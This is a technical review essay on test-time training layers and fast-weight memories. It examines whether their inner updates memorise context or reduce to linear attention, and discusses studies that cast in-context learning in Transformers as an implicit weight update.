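The fast weights of a test-time training layer can form a small neural network, which the layer trains by gradient descent while the model reads. The designers of these layers describe this inner training as memorising the context. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) dispute that description in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, partly because the models they tested worked just as well when the inner loop used gradient ascent, which pushes the loss up instead of down. This is strong evidence that these models don't need to minimise their inner loss. But that loss has no error term, so the experiments don't show whether error correction helps in other designs.

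### A small network trained on keys and values

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, introduced the layers. The slow weights compute a key k, a value v and a query q for each token, as in attention. The fast weights belong to a network f, and the inner loss is the error in predicting the value from the key:

½‖f(k) − v‖²

The layer takes a gradient step on this loss, then passes the query through the updated network. Its output is f(q).

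If the fast network f is a single matrix, the update is the delta rule. f can also have two matrices, A and B, with a nonlinear function between them. In that case, the upper matrix B follows the delta rule with the hidden activity h in place of the key, and the lower matrix A receives its error by backpropagation through B.

Some designs instead use the loss −v · f(k), so gradient descent updates both matrices using v in place of the error. The upper matrix receives a Hebbian update, η v hᵀ, while the change to the lower matrix still depends on B.

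### TTT layers, Titans and LaCT

Training compresses a huge amount of text into a language model's weights, and Sun and colleagues want a layer to compress its context in the same way. In their models, each gradient step lowered the inner loss, and the loss also fell as the layer read more of the text. The outer loop trains the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, so it determines which prediction task the inner loop works on.

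To speed up the inner loop, Sun and colleagues computed gradients for 16 tokens at a time, all from the same weights. Larger batches were faster but gave worse predictions. Their models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, matched Mamba, a leading recurrent design, on texts of 8,000 tokens. On longer texts, their models' predictions kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, whereas Mamba's stopped after 16,000.

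Later designs changed the inner optimiser. *Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time* adds momentum and weight decay, according to *ParaTTT* (2026). *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaCT, which updates its fast weights only once per chunk of 2,000 to 1 million tokens. Earlier test-time training layers often used less than 5% of a GPU's computing capacity. Large chunks raised this to as much as 70%, which allowed fast weights as large as 40% of the model's parameters. Ordinary attention over a short window handles the order of tokens within a chunk.

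LaCT's fast network has three matrices, and its loss is −v · f(k). LaCT can orthogonalise each update, which sets all the singular values of the update matrix to about 1, and it rescales the fast weights after every step. Zhang and colleagues describe the goal of such layers as encoding all keys and values into a fixed-size memory as accurately as possible. Their strongest results are on images and video. One model rendered new views of a scene from 128 photographs, or about 1 million tokens, with better quality than 3D Gaussian Splatting, a standard method that fits a 3D model to each scene. They also adapted a 14-billion-parameter video generator to sequences of 56,000 tokens.

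A more recent design, E²-TTT, computes gradients once per chunk but gives each token its own step size, momentum and decay. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that a version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens, found a hidden passkey in 93.6% of texts with 16,000 tokens, while LaCT found it in 3.0%. E²-TTT averaged 43.6% on extracting facts from real documents, compared with 53.3% for a Transformer with full attention.

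### Running the inner loop backwards

Liu and colleagues tested a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters, a LaCT model for view synthesis, and the image classifier ViT³, which they call ViTTT. They reasoned that if the inner loop memorises keys and values, lowering the inner loss should improve the model's predictions, and querying the memory with the wrong vector should harm them.

Liu and colleagues first ran trained LaCT models with more inner gradient steps than in training. The inner loss fell, but text prediction and image quality got steadily worse. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because the outer loop had prepared the slow weights for a fixed number of steps. Liu and colleagues themselves attribute the decline to this difference in step count. A better test would train each model with the number of steps it uses at test time. *GradMem* (2026) shows such training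 is possible. Its model writes each context into memory with several gradient steps, and the outer loop trains through all of them.

For the other changes, Liu and colleagues trained new models from scratch. The table shows perplexity for language, the signal-to-noise ratio of rendered images in decibels (higher is better), and accuracy on ImageNet.

| Version | Language | View synthesis | ImageNet (%) |
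|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent in the inner loop | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Keys used as queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |
| Inner loop updates only the last layer | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63 |
| Reduced to linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54 |

Gradient ascent increases the inner loss at every step, yet the models performed about as well as before. Replacing the queries with keys also changed little.

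The result with keys as queries is compatible with the layer acting as a memory. In LaCT's language model, a token reads fast weights written only by earlier chunks, so a key used as a query retrieves useful information stored for similar earlier tokens rather than its own entry. Tandon and colleagues made a similar change to a key-value layer, reusing its prediction from the key as the output, and the loss rose by only 0.001. They suggest that attention over nearby tokens already supplies the local context.

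Liu and colleagues also plotted queries and keys from a trained model and found that the two occupy different regions. They argue that a network trained on keys cannot give reliable outputs for unfamiliar queries. This concern is reasonable for a nonlinear network, but in ordinary attention, queries and keys also come from different matrices, and a lookup needs only a large dot product between the query and the right key.

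### Linear attention with changing keys and values

Liu and colleagues explain these results with a theorem. Suppose the last layer of the fast network is a matrix B without a bias. Each gradient step on B adds an outer product, so after t tokens

Bₜ = B₀ + g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + … + gₜhₜᵀ

Here hᵢ is the hidden activity that key kᵢ produced when the layer wrote it, and gᵢ is −η times the gradient of the inner loss with respect to the network's output. The layer's output is Bₜ multiplied by the hidden activity for the query. This has the form of linear attention, with each hᵢ as a key and each gᵢ as a value. Momentum only rescales the values.

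The theorem is correct, but it covers very different kinds of memory. In ordinary linear attention, a token's key and value depend only on that token's vector. In the theorem, hᵢ also depends on the lower fast weights, which earlier tokens have changed. With the squared-error loss, the value is

gᵢ = η(vᵢ − f(kᵢ))

which depends on what the whole network has stored so far. DeltaNet's corrected values are the single-matrix case, which *Vision-TTT* (2026) describes as linear attention with adapted values. A layer can therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still correct its errors.

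LaCT and ViTTT both use the loss −v · f(k), for which gᵢ is ηvᵢ, so they do not correct errors in this way. LaCT's last fast layer is then close to a Hebbian memory, with features that change as the lower layers learn. This supports half of Liu and colleagues' conclusion. But linear attention is itself an associative memory, so calling the layer linear attention does not show that it stores no associations.

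Orthogonalisation fits the theorem less well, because Liu and colleagues write the result as a sum of separately orthogonalised outer products, while LaCT orthogonalises the accumulated update, which generally gives a different matrix. Suppose a chunk contains one key-value pair ten times and another once, with the two keys orthogonal to each other and the two values likewise. A Hebbian sum stores the first pair ten times as strongly as the second, while orthogonalisation stores both with the same strength. Orthogonalisation therefore limits the effect of repetition, which is one of the main weaknesses of the Hebbian update, without computing an error.

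### The cost of the reduced version

Liu and colleagues turned LaCT into linear attention one step at a time. Restricting the inner updates to the last layer improved perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93, the best result. They then removed weight rescaling, replaced the fast network with a single matrix, and removed separate step sizes and momentum, and perplexity was still 15.97. Removing orthogonalisation raised it to 16.80.

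The fully reduced model is therefore 0.87 worse than the best version, but only 0.37 worse than the original LaCT. Almost all of the 0.87 comes from removing orthogonalisation, the component that least resembles linear attention. In view synthesis, the reduced model scored 0.24 decibels below the best version, and most of that loss came from reducing the fast network to a single matrix. On ImageNet, the reduced model did slightly better than the original.

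The simpler versions are also faster. When only the last layer changes and nothing rescales it, the model can process chunks in parallel, which made LaCT's training 1.19 times as fast. Backpropagating into the lower fast layers did not improve any of the three models, which is the most important result for comparing learning rules.

Perplexity may miss much of what the fast weights do, though. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* describes a version of E²-TTT that replaces each token's momentum and decay with averages for the chunk. On texts of 8,000 tokens, this version's passkey accuracy was 6.8%, no better than that of a model with only the attention window, while the full version's was 95.4%. Yet its perplexity on a standard language test was slightly better than the full version's, 15.6 against 15.8. Liu and colleagues' language results are all perplexities,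 so gradient ascent or the reduction to linear attention could have affected retrieval without changing their figures much.

### Why retraining can absorb the sign

When f is a single matrix and the loss is −v · f(k), gradient descent adds ηvkᵀ to the matrix and gradient ascent subtracts it. If the slow weights learn to produce −v instead of v, ascent makes the same update that descent made with v.

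With squared error, reversing the value is not enough. Suppose a key of length 1 currently returns 0.6, the correct value is −1, and the step size is 0.5. The table shows what the key returns after one write.

| Inner loss | Descent, with value −1 | Ascent, with value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −v · f(k) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Squared error | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Gradient descent on squared error halves the old content before adding the new. Gradient ascent multiplies the old content by 1.5, so errors grow.

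Hu (2026) replied directly to Liu and colleagues in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, proving a more general version of the first case. The proof covers a fast network with several layers, the loss −v · f(k) and a last layer without a bias. If one reverses the signs of both the last layer's starting weights and the slow matrix that reads the network's output, ascent produces the same outputs as descent at every step, and the lower fast layers change in the same way. One would therefore expect equal performance after retraining whether or not the fast weights act as a memory.

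If gradient ascent and descent can perform the same computation, as Hu's proof suggests, the 0.24 difference in perplexity between the two LaCT models may largely reflect variation between training runs. The reduced model's perplexity is 0.37 worse than the original's, which is not much larger, so chance may affect that result too.

Hu trained a small fast-weight classifier with squared error, using either gradient descent or gradient ascent in the inner loop. Each episode had eight classes and 12 labelled examples. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 79.5% with descent and 70.4% with ascent, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The network could partly adapt to ascent, but the direction of the update still affected accuracy.

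### Error correction in trained layers

Hu then tested two of Sun and colleagues' trained language models, whose inner loss is a squared error. Hu kept all the slow weights fixed and changed only the inner update. The table shows perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

| Inner update | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Without the prediction, same update size | 13.13 | 11.66 |
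| None | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Reversed sign | 2,596 | 1,530 |

The models depend heavily on their fast weights, since stopping the updates raised perplexity more than fourfold. Removing the prediction term from the error raised perplexity by only 2.8 to 2.9%. On this text, writing new content to the memory mattered far more than subtracting what the memory already returned.

The effect is small partly because of how these layers compute their loss. They normalise the prediction before comparing it with the target, and Hu showed that the prediction then contributes almost nothing to the gradient at the start of training. In the trained models, its contribution was about a quarter the size of the whole gradient. The rest of the update still depends on the current fast weights, so removing the prediction does not leave a purely Hebbian rule. The novel also doesn't specifically test error correction,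 which should matter most when a text changes a fact it stated earlier.

*DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the inner-loop update rules on retrieval. The study trained language models with about 0.5 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over three tests of finding a fact hidden in a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Inner updates | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| LaCT, gradients from the current fast weights | 28.25 |
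| LaCT, gradients from the starting fast weights | 37.87 |
| Two matrices, each with its own delta rule | 50.47 |
| Full attention, for comparison | 72.42 |

The second version's updates don't depend on what the memory has already stored, and it did better than the first. So making updates depend on earlier writes didn't help when the layer updated all its matrices together. But in the best fast-weight model, updates do depend on earlier writes. Its two matrices both learn to predict the value, the first from the key and the second from the first one's output. Each is updated from its own error only, and no gradient passes between them.

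Li and colleagues suggest that a nonlinear network is hard to train in a single pass. When they fitted memories to keys and values from a full-attention model, a single matrix could have a lower error than a two-layer network after one pass, and the two-layer network needed more passes to do better. This difficulty could also explain why Liu and colleagues got their best results by updating only the last layer. The comparison is confounded by update frequency, because the new model updates after every token and both LaCT versions update after every 512 tokens.

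### Learning from the next token

Predicting values from keys is only a proxy for the model's real task, next-token prediction, and *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the proxy will help with that task. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which each fast layer's target is its own activity at the next position. In end-to-end test-time training, Tandon and colleagues replace layer-specific targets with the model's next-token loss in the inner loop.

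The model is a Transformer whose attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one gradient step on the average next-token loss to update the MLPs in the last quarter of its blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. The attention layers stay fixed because updating them made the outer loop unstable.

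The outer loop runs the inner updates on each training text as it would at test time, measures the loss along the way, and backpropagates through the updates to train the starting weights. This training was essential in a toy model without attention, where inner gradient steps from ordinarily trained weights hardly improved predictions, while the same steps from weights trained by the outer loop brought performance close to that of full attention.

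Tandon and colleagues also converted a LaCT-style model into their own step by step. With 760 million parameters and texts of 8,000 tokens, the key-value version had a loss of 2.818, versus 2.827 for the Transformer without inner updates. Replacing the key-value loss with the next-token loss lowered the model's loss to 2.806, and then updating fewer but larger MLPs lowered it to 2.805.

The main results are for models with 3 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The method kept about the same small lead over full attention at every length, while Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and the key-value version fell behind as texts grew longer. It processed a text of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention, but took 3.4 times as long to train on texts of 8,000 tokens.

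### What the fast weights retain

The best evidence that the model learns from distant context is a comparison with the same Transformer without inner updates. At 128,000 tokens, the version without updates had the highest loss of all the models tested, and adding the updates gave it the lowest. Information from beyond the attention window must therefore have reached the predictions through the fast weights.

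The fast weights did not retain isolated details, however. When tested on finding a passkey hidden in a text, the model succeeded in 46% of texts with 16,000 tokens, 24% with 32,000, 13% with 64,000 and 6% with 128,000. These figures are close to the share of each text that fits into the attention window: 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. A model with full attention found the passkey at least 99% of the time. The fast weights seem to store what helps with prediction in general, such as a text's subject and style, and a random passkey does not help until the model is asked for it.

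Some of the lead over full attention is already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any inner update, so that part does not come from adapting to the context. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the beginning of a text because later updates will adapt them to the rest. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) examines the same loss curves and finds that the lead stays roughly constant up to 8,000 tokens. If the updates made the model learn better from nearby examples than attention alone, the lead should grow over that range.

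### Why the critique does not cover this method

Liu and colleagues explicitly limit their study to layers that bind keys to values. In those layers, the slow weights produce the targets, so the outer loop can reverse a target's sign or give it a meaning unrelated to memorisation. In end-to-end training, the target is the actual next token in the text, which the slow weights cannot change. The gradient at the output is the difference between the predicted probabilities and that token. A lower inner loss is, by definition, better performance on the model's task.

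The theorem's algebra would still apply to each matrix separately, since every gradient step on a matrix adds an outer product. But the "values" would be errors backpropagated from the model's next-token predictions, so describing the update as linear attention would not make it Hebbian.

### Dense feedback at scale

Next-token training gives the inner loop a true target at every position, which makes it the largest example here of dense feedback. The results show that gradient updates through several blocks can work under these conditions in a model with billions of parameters. The updates required safeguards, including large batches and fixed attention layers, which is consistent with the instability Chaudhary found with gradient plasticity in eight-layer networks.

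They do not show that dense feedback favours gradient updates over Hebbian ones. The key-value version also uses gradient descent and has a target at every token, so its higher loss reflects the choice of target, not the amount of feedback. Within key-value layers, where feedback is equally dense, Liu and colleagues found that Hebbian-like writes to the last layer did as well as deeper gradient updates, and Li and colleagues found that local delta rules did better.

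A direct test would vary how many tokens count towards the inner loss while the model reads the same text. The loss is an average over 1,000 tokens, so researchers could compute it from all 1,000, from 100 or from 10. They could then repeat the test with a Hebbian write in the same MLPs, using the next token's embedding as the value.

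## Standard Transformer blocks: context as a temporary change to the MLP

In end-to-end test-time training, a model updates the weights of some of its MLPs as it reads. An ordinary Transformer keeps its MLP weights fixed, but Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a block gives the same output with context as it would without context but with suitably changed MLP weights. They argue that this may be why language models can learn from their prompts. The proof is correct, but it applies to any layer that changes the MLP's input, so it doesn't show that the network has learned or stored anything. Later experiments looked for a single weight change that works for many queries, with mixed results.

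### Moving the context into the weights

Let a be the attention layer's output for the last token of a prompt when that token stands alone, and a + δ its output when the context comes first. The MLP's first matrix W then computes W(a + δ). The aim is to find a change ΔW that gives the same result from a alone:

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔWa = Wδ. One solution is

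ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖²

Multiplying this by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers as before.

For example, let W = [1 2; 4 3], a = (2, 1) and δ = (1, 2), with a semicolon between the rows of a matrix. With context, the input is (3, 3) and W returns (9, 21). To get this from a, we need Wδ = (5, 10) and ‖a‖² = 5, which give

ΔW = [2 1; 4 2]

The new matrix W + ΔW is [3 3; 8 5], and multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (9, 21) again.

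The second row of ΔW is twice the first. Every row of an outer product is a multiple of the same vector, here a, so the matrix has rank one. Its output depends only on the component of the input along a. Dherin and colleagues show that no matrix with the required effect has a smaller norm.

Most Transformer blocks also have a skip connection, which adds the attention output to the MLP's output. This carries the shift δ directly to the block's output, and adding δ to the MLP's final bias accounts for it.

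### Adding one token at a time

The same formula can describe a prompt as it grows. Let W₀ be the trained matrix, a₀ the attention output for the query alone, and aᵢ the output for the same query after i context tokens. The next token changes the equivalent weights by

Wᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢ = W₀(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ)a₀ᵀ/‖a₀‖²

Dherin and colleagues point out that this has the form of online gradient descent, which takes one step per data point. The step size is 1/‖a₀‖², and the loss, which differs for each token, is −vᵀWa₀, where v is W₀(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ). Linear attention has a loss of the same form, with the key in place of a₀.

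This loss contains no target, so lowering it does not necessarily improve the prediction. Any sequence of matrices would also resemble gradient descent in this way, because one can treat the difference between two consecutive matrices as the gradient of a linear loss.

The paper also divides the same prompt in a second way. It moves the effect of the first token into the weights, then that of the second, and so on, leaving the remaining tokens in the context and the block's output unchanged. These updates generally can't be written as gradient steps, so the same behaviour is consistent with two different sequences of weight updates.

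### The regression experiments

Dherin and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, with a new function in each prompt. They trained a single block, computed ΔW for each test prompt, and gave the altered block only the query. Its loss matched that of the original block with context at every checkpoint during training, so the formula works just as well before the block has learned the task.

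They also measured how much each additional example changed the equivalent weights. Over 100 trials, the changes shrank towards zero as the context grew, as they would in a converging learning process. But softmax attention computes a weighted average, and adding one item to an average of i similar items changes it by an amount roughly proportional to 1/i. An untrained attention layer should therefore produce a similar curve.

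The third experiment compared the implicit updates with real fine-tuning. The inputs had two dimensions, and the researchers pretrained the block on prompts with 50 examples. For a new function, they fine-tuned only the MLP's weight matrix by gradient descent, one example at a time. They compared the loss on a test query after this fine-tuning with the loss after applying ΔW for the same number of examples. Averaged over 100 trials, the two losses fell similarly but not identically.

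By the identity, the loss with ΔW equals the block's ordinary in-context loss, so the experiment compares in-context learning with fine-tuning. Both improve with more examples, but they could have similar loss curves without making similar changes to the weights.

### Later blocks and larger models

The first version of the proof covered only the last token and a single block. In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to all token positions, later blocks, and blocks with skip connections and layer normalisation. Their general formula is

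ΔWᵢ = W(gᵢ − f)fᵀ/‖f‖²

where gᵢ is the MLP's input for token i with context, and f is its input for the query alone. In five-block networks trained on regression, the altered blocks closely matched the originals.

Innocenti and Achour also compared the directions of the updates. The pattern of similarities between different tokens' updates looked much the same in every block, but comparing the last token's updates across blocks showed no particular pattern. All updates within a block share the vector f, so the similarity between two tokens' updates depends only on the vectors W(gᵢ − f).

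The identity requires little, as its extension to earlier tokens shows. The vector f always comes from the query, so the altered block can receive the last token and return the output for the third token. ΔW then includes the difference between those two tokens as well as the effect of context.

Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, adapted the method to current language models. The MLPs in Google's Gemma 3, for example, have no biases and two input matrices each. The researchers made a rank-one change to each matrix and absorbed the skip connection's share into the scale of the final normalisation. They changed the blocks in order, so that each one passed the correct output to the next.

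In one test, the prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. When both models used 32-bit numbers, the altered model produced the same tokens without the prompt as the original did with it. With less precise 16-bit numbers, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%. The method also worked with an image in the context and on another language model, Falcon.

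These changes cannot replace the prompt in practice. The researchers had to compute new weights for every generated token, and each time they first ran the original model with the full context to find the outputs the altered model should reproduce.

### An identity that holds for any shift

The derivation holds for any δ, whether or not it came from attention or improved the prediction. Dherin and colleagues note that a recurrent layer would work equally well. A prompt of random words also has an equivalent ΔW, as does one that makes the answer worse, so the existence of ΔW can't explain why examples improve predictions. The explanation has to come from δ, in particular from how training led the attention layer to produce a shift that the MLP turns into the right answer.

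In the language model GPT-J, each block runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so a block's attention output never enters that block's MLP. Goldwaser and colleagues can still attribute the whole effect of attention to a change in the MLP's output weights, even though the attention layer did not affect the MLP's computation.

They also note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and that changing the last layer alone could in theory reproduce the entire effect of the context. They chose rank-one changes spread over all layers partly because these are small and easy to interpret. They state that the equivalence does not imply that a Transformer runs this learning algorithm.

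### A different update for every query

A stored memory should work for more than one query. Suppose a second token in the earlier example has the attention output (1, −2) without context, and the context again adds δ = (1, 2). With context, W returns (2, 8). Without context, W + ΔW returns only (−3, −2) if ΔW is the change computed for the first token, because (1, −2) is orthogonal to (2, 1) and ΔW therefore adds nothing. The second token needs its own change, [1 −2; 2 −4].

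A standard Transformer keeps the list of keys and values from token to token but recomputes ΔW from that list for each token. ΔW is therefore not a fast weight by the earlier test, which requires a change to last beyond the current token.

Linear attention is different. Suppose its fast-weight matrix M holds the context, Q is the matrix that turns a token's vector x into a query, and a skip connection adds x to the result. If we ignore normalisation and the token's own key and value, the MLP's first matrix computes

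W(x + MQx) = (W + WMQ)x

The change WMQ is the same for every later token, so in this case the context acts as one stored weight change. The stored part, M, is a Hebbian sum.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, show what goes wrong with softmax attention. They also express each stored pair's contribution with an outer product vkᵀ, but its step size depends on the query. Compared with a reference query, the step size changes by the factor

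(eˢ − 1)/s

where s is the difference between the pair's score for the new query and its score for the reference. The factor is close to 1 when s is small, but it is 3.2 when s is 2 and 0.43 when s is −2. The softmax's normalisation also changes with the query. A fixed matrix has to freeze these quantities, so it is accurate only for queries near the reference.

### Whether the update is Hebbian

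ΔW is an outer product, like a Hebbian update, but its two vectors are not activities that occur together. The vector a is the output attention would have produced without the context, which the network never computes while processing the full prompt. The other vector, Wδ, is the difference between a run with the context and a run without it.

The formula also fits the delta rule. If the key is a, the target is W(a + δ) and the step size is 1/‖a‖², the delta rule gives

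(W(a + δ) − Wa)aᵀ/‖a‖² = (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖²

which is ΔW. But the target is the output that the context has already produced, so the "error" requires the result that the update is supposed to explain.

For any vector w that is not orthogonal to a, the matrix (Wδ)wᵀ/(w · a) has the same effect on a. The researchers, not the network, selected this outer product, in which w = a, by requiring the smallest change.

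### Why the identity may still be useful

Dherin and colleagues see the identity's generality as a strength. Earlier accounts of how attention layers could perform gradient descent relied on linear attention and on prompts made of regression examples, whereas the identity covers softmax attention and any text. They think in-context learning may depend less on the details of attention than on the ability of ordinary neural networks to turn a change in input into an equivalent change in weights. They suggest judging different context-reading layers by the weight changes they produce.

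They also connect the identity to methods for editing language models. One method, ROME, inserts a fact through a rank-one change to an MLP. Another adds a fixed "task vector" to a model's activations, which is similar to changing a bias. If prompts and edits have similar effects, the identity could help researchers turn a prompt into a lasting edit.

This idea is testable. If a prompt acts much like a stored weight change, a change computed from a few queries should also work on new queries.

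### One fixed change for many queries

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tested this on a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. For several inputs, they ran the model with and without an instruction and recorded each aᵢ and δᵢ. They then looked for the single matrix that best reproduced all the shifts:

ΔW = (the sum of Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(the sum of aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Like the least-squares formula for sequence prediction, this is a Hebbian sum corrected for overlap between keys. Here the keys are the vectors aᵢ and the values are Wδᵢ. In the two-token example, the keys are orthogonal and have the same length, so the result is the sum of the two changes, [3 −1; 6 −2], which works for both tokens. Mazzawi and colleagues also added the average of the shifts δᵢ as a fixed vector.

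They computed each change from five or ten examples and tested it on new inputs without the instruction. The translation scores measure similarity in meaning, and the others measure accuracy.

| Task | Original model with instruction (%) | Altered model without instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Translating French words | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translating Spanish words | 98.4 | 95.0 |
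| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |

A fixed change also worked for rewriting toxic comments. It lowered toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the instruction, but preserved the comments' meaning less well than the instruction did.

These results provide support that the identity alone can't, because the same weight change worked on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to compute it. However, the model could already add, translate and name capitals, so the change mainly had to indicate which task to perform. The fixed vector might be enough for that. Testing the vector and the matrix separately would show how much each contributes.

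Invented dictionaries are a better test of learning because the model can't know their entries in advance. The original model answered every question correctly with the dictionary in its prompt. The table shows the accuracy of the altered model without the dictionary.

| Entries in the dictionary | Same question wording (%) | New question wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 83.3 |
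| 8 | 99 | 79.1 |
| 16 | 98 | 53.0 |
| 32 | 91 | 42.7 |

The altered weights clearly store some of the entries, but the model has trouble retrieving them when the question changes. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the wording of the questions. The text they used to compute the weight change also included the model's answers, so the high scores with familiar wording may partly reflect learned links between those questions and their answers.

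Even perfect transfer would show only that a fixed weight change can reproduce a prompt's effect. The researchers computed the change by comparing runs with and without the prompt, which the model doesn't do when it reads. Testing whether the change also reproduces the prompted model's mistakes would be more informative than measuring average accuracy. With the instruction, for example, the model gets 21% of the capitals wrong. If the altered model gave the same wrong answers for the same countries, the fixed change would probably capture more of how the prompt works.

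## Pretrained language models: what measurements of their internals show

Mazzawi and colleagues showed that an externally computed weight change can partly reproduce the effect of a prompt, but this doesn't reveal how an unmodified language model learns from the prompt. There is only weak evidence that putting examples in the prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them (continuing its training with those examples). Experiments that alter a model's internals give more support to two other mechanisms. Induction heads retrieve associations from the context, much as a fast-weight memory would, and function vectors specify which task to perform, often one the model could already do.

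### Prompting as implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, started from linear attention. They removed the softmax from an attention head and separated the effect of the query's own tokens from that of the n example tokens:

output = (W₀ + v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ)q

W₀ comes from the query's tokens, so the examples act like a change to W₀. Fine-tuning a linear layer also adds a sum of outer products, and the first vector in each product is an error. By analogy, Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. But the algebra doesn't require the values to be errors. If they aren't errors, the update is the plain Hebbian sum, so the fine-tuning claim depends on experiments.

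They tested two GPT models on six classification datasets, mostly about sentiment. Each model answered without examples, with up to 32 examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on the same examples. Fine-tuning made one pass through the examples in the same order as in the prompt and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. The smaller model's accuracy averaged about 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with examples in the prompt. The table shows how similar the prompted and fine-tuned models were.

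| Measure | 1.3 billion parameters | 2.7 billion parameters | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that the prompt also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine similarity of changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention to the query's tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random attention |

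Any accurate method would score well on the first measure. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model with the prompt answered 92.7% of all questions correctly and made 91.8% of the corrections that fine-tuning made. The result would suggest a shared mechanism only if the prompt were more likely to fix the errors that fine-tuning fixes than the errors that fine-tuning leaves.

Dai and colleagues also modified attention by analogy with momentum, adding a fading sum of past values to its output. In a 350-million-parameter model, this lowered perplexity from 15.14 to 15.02 and raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. These gains are only indirect support, because the change also gives recent tokens more weight, which can help language models for other reasons.

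### Problems with the similarity scores

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that two unrelated changes can look similar on the second measure because Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length 1 before computing how it changed. Suppose z is the output without examples, and r and r′ are unrelated random vectors, each √3 times as long as z. Then z + r and z + r′ are both about twice as long as z, and after scaling, the changes point along r − z and r′ − z. Both include −z, which gives them a cosine similarity of 1/4, higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the measurement on a 1.3-billion-parameter model without the scaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

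The attention measure compared the attention weights themselves instead of how they changed. Deutch and colleagues corrected this problem too, then applied both measures to untrained models, which cannot learn in context. The table shows their results averaged over five datasets.

| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
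| Untrained, except for embeddings and normalisation | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Completely untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Pretraining does not raise the score on the first measure, so the similarity cannot be evidence of a learned mechanism. The hypothesis remains possible on the second measure, because the pretrained model scores higher on average, though not on every dataset.

Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads a prompt, the change in a layer depends only on the layers below it, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient for that layer also depends on the layers above. They therefore tried a variant of gradient descent that turns each layer's output directly into a next-token prediction and updates the layer from that error alone. Over six datasets, this raised the two corrected scores from 0.102 to 0.167 and from 0.267 to 0.336. Using a separate error for each layer thus fits the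 data somewhat better than backpropagation through the whole model, but the scores remain low. The variant also made larger updates, which may explain some of the gain.

These objections apply to the claim that a prompt fine-tunes the language model itself. In von Oswald and colleagues' regression experiments, attention performed gradient descent instead on a small linear model whose targets came from the input. That computation needs no signal from higher layers.

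### Sensitivity to the order of examples

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi argue that even if a Transformer with suitable weights can perform gradient descent, that doesn't show that pretraining gives a language model those weights.

One of their arguments is that, at the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's real matrices have far fewer values near zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because rotating all the token vectors, and the weight matrices with them, would fill the hand-built matrices with nonzero numbers without changing the computation.

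Their main argument is that gradient descent on all examples at once cannot be equivalent to prompting, because it ignores the order of the examples and prompting does not. When they gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders, its predicted word probabilities varied much more with prompting than with fine-tuning.

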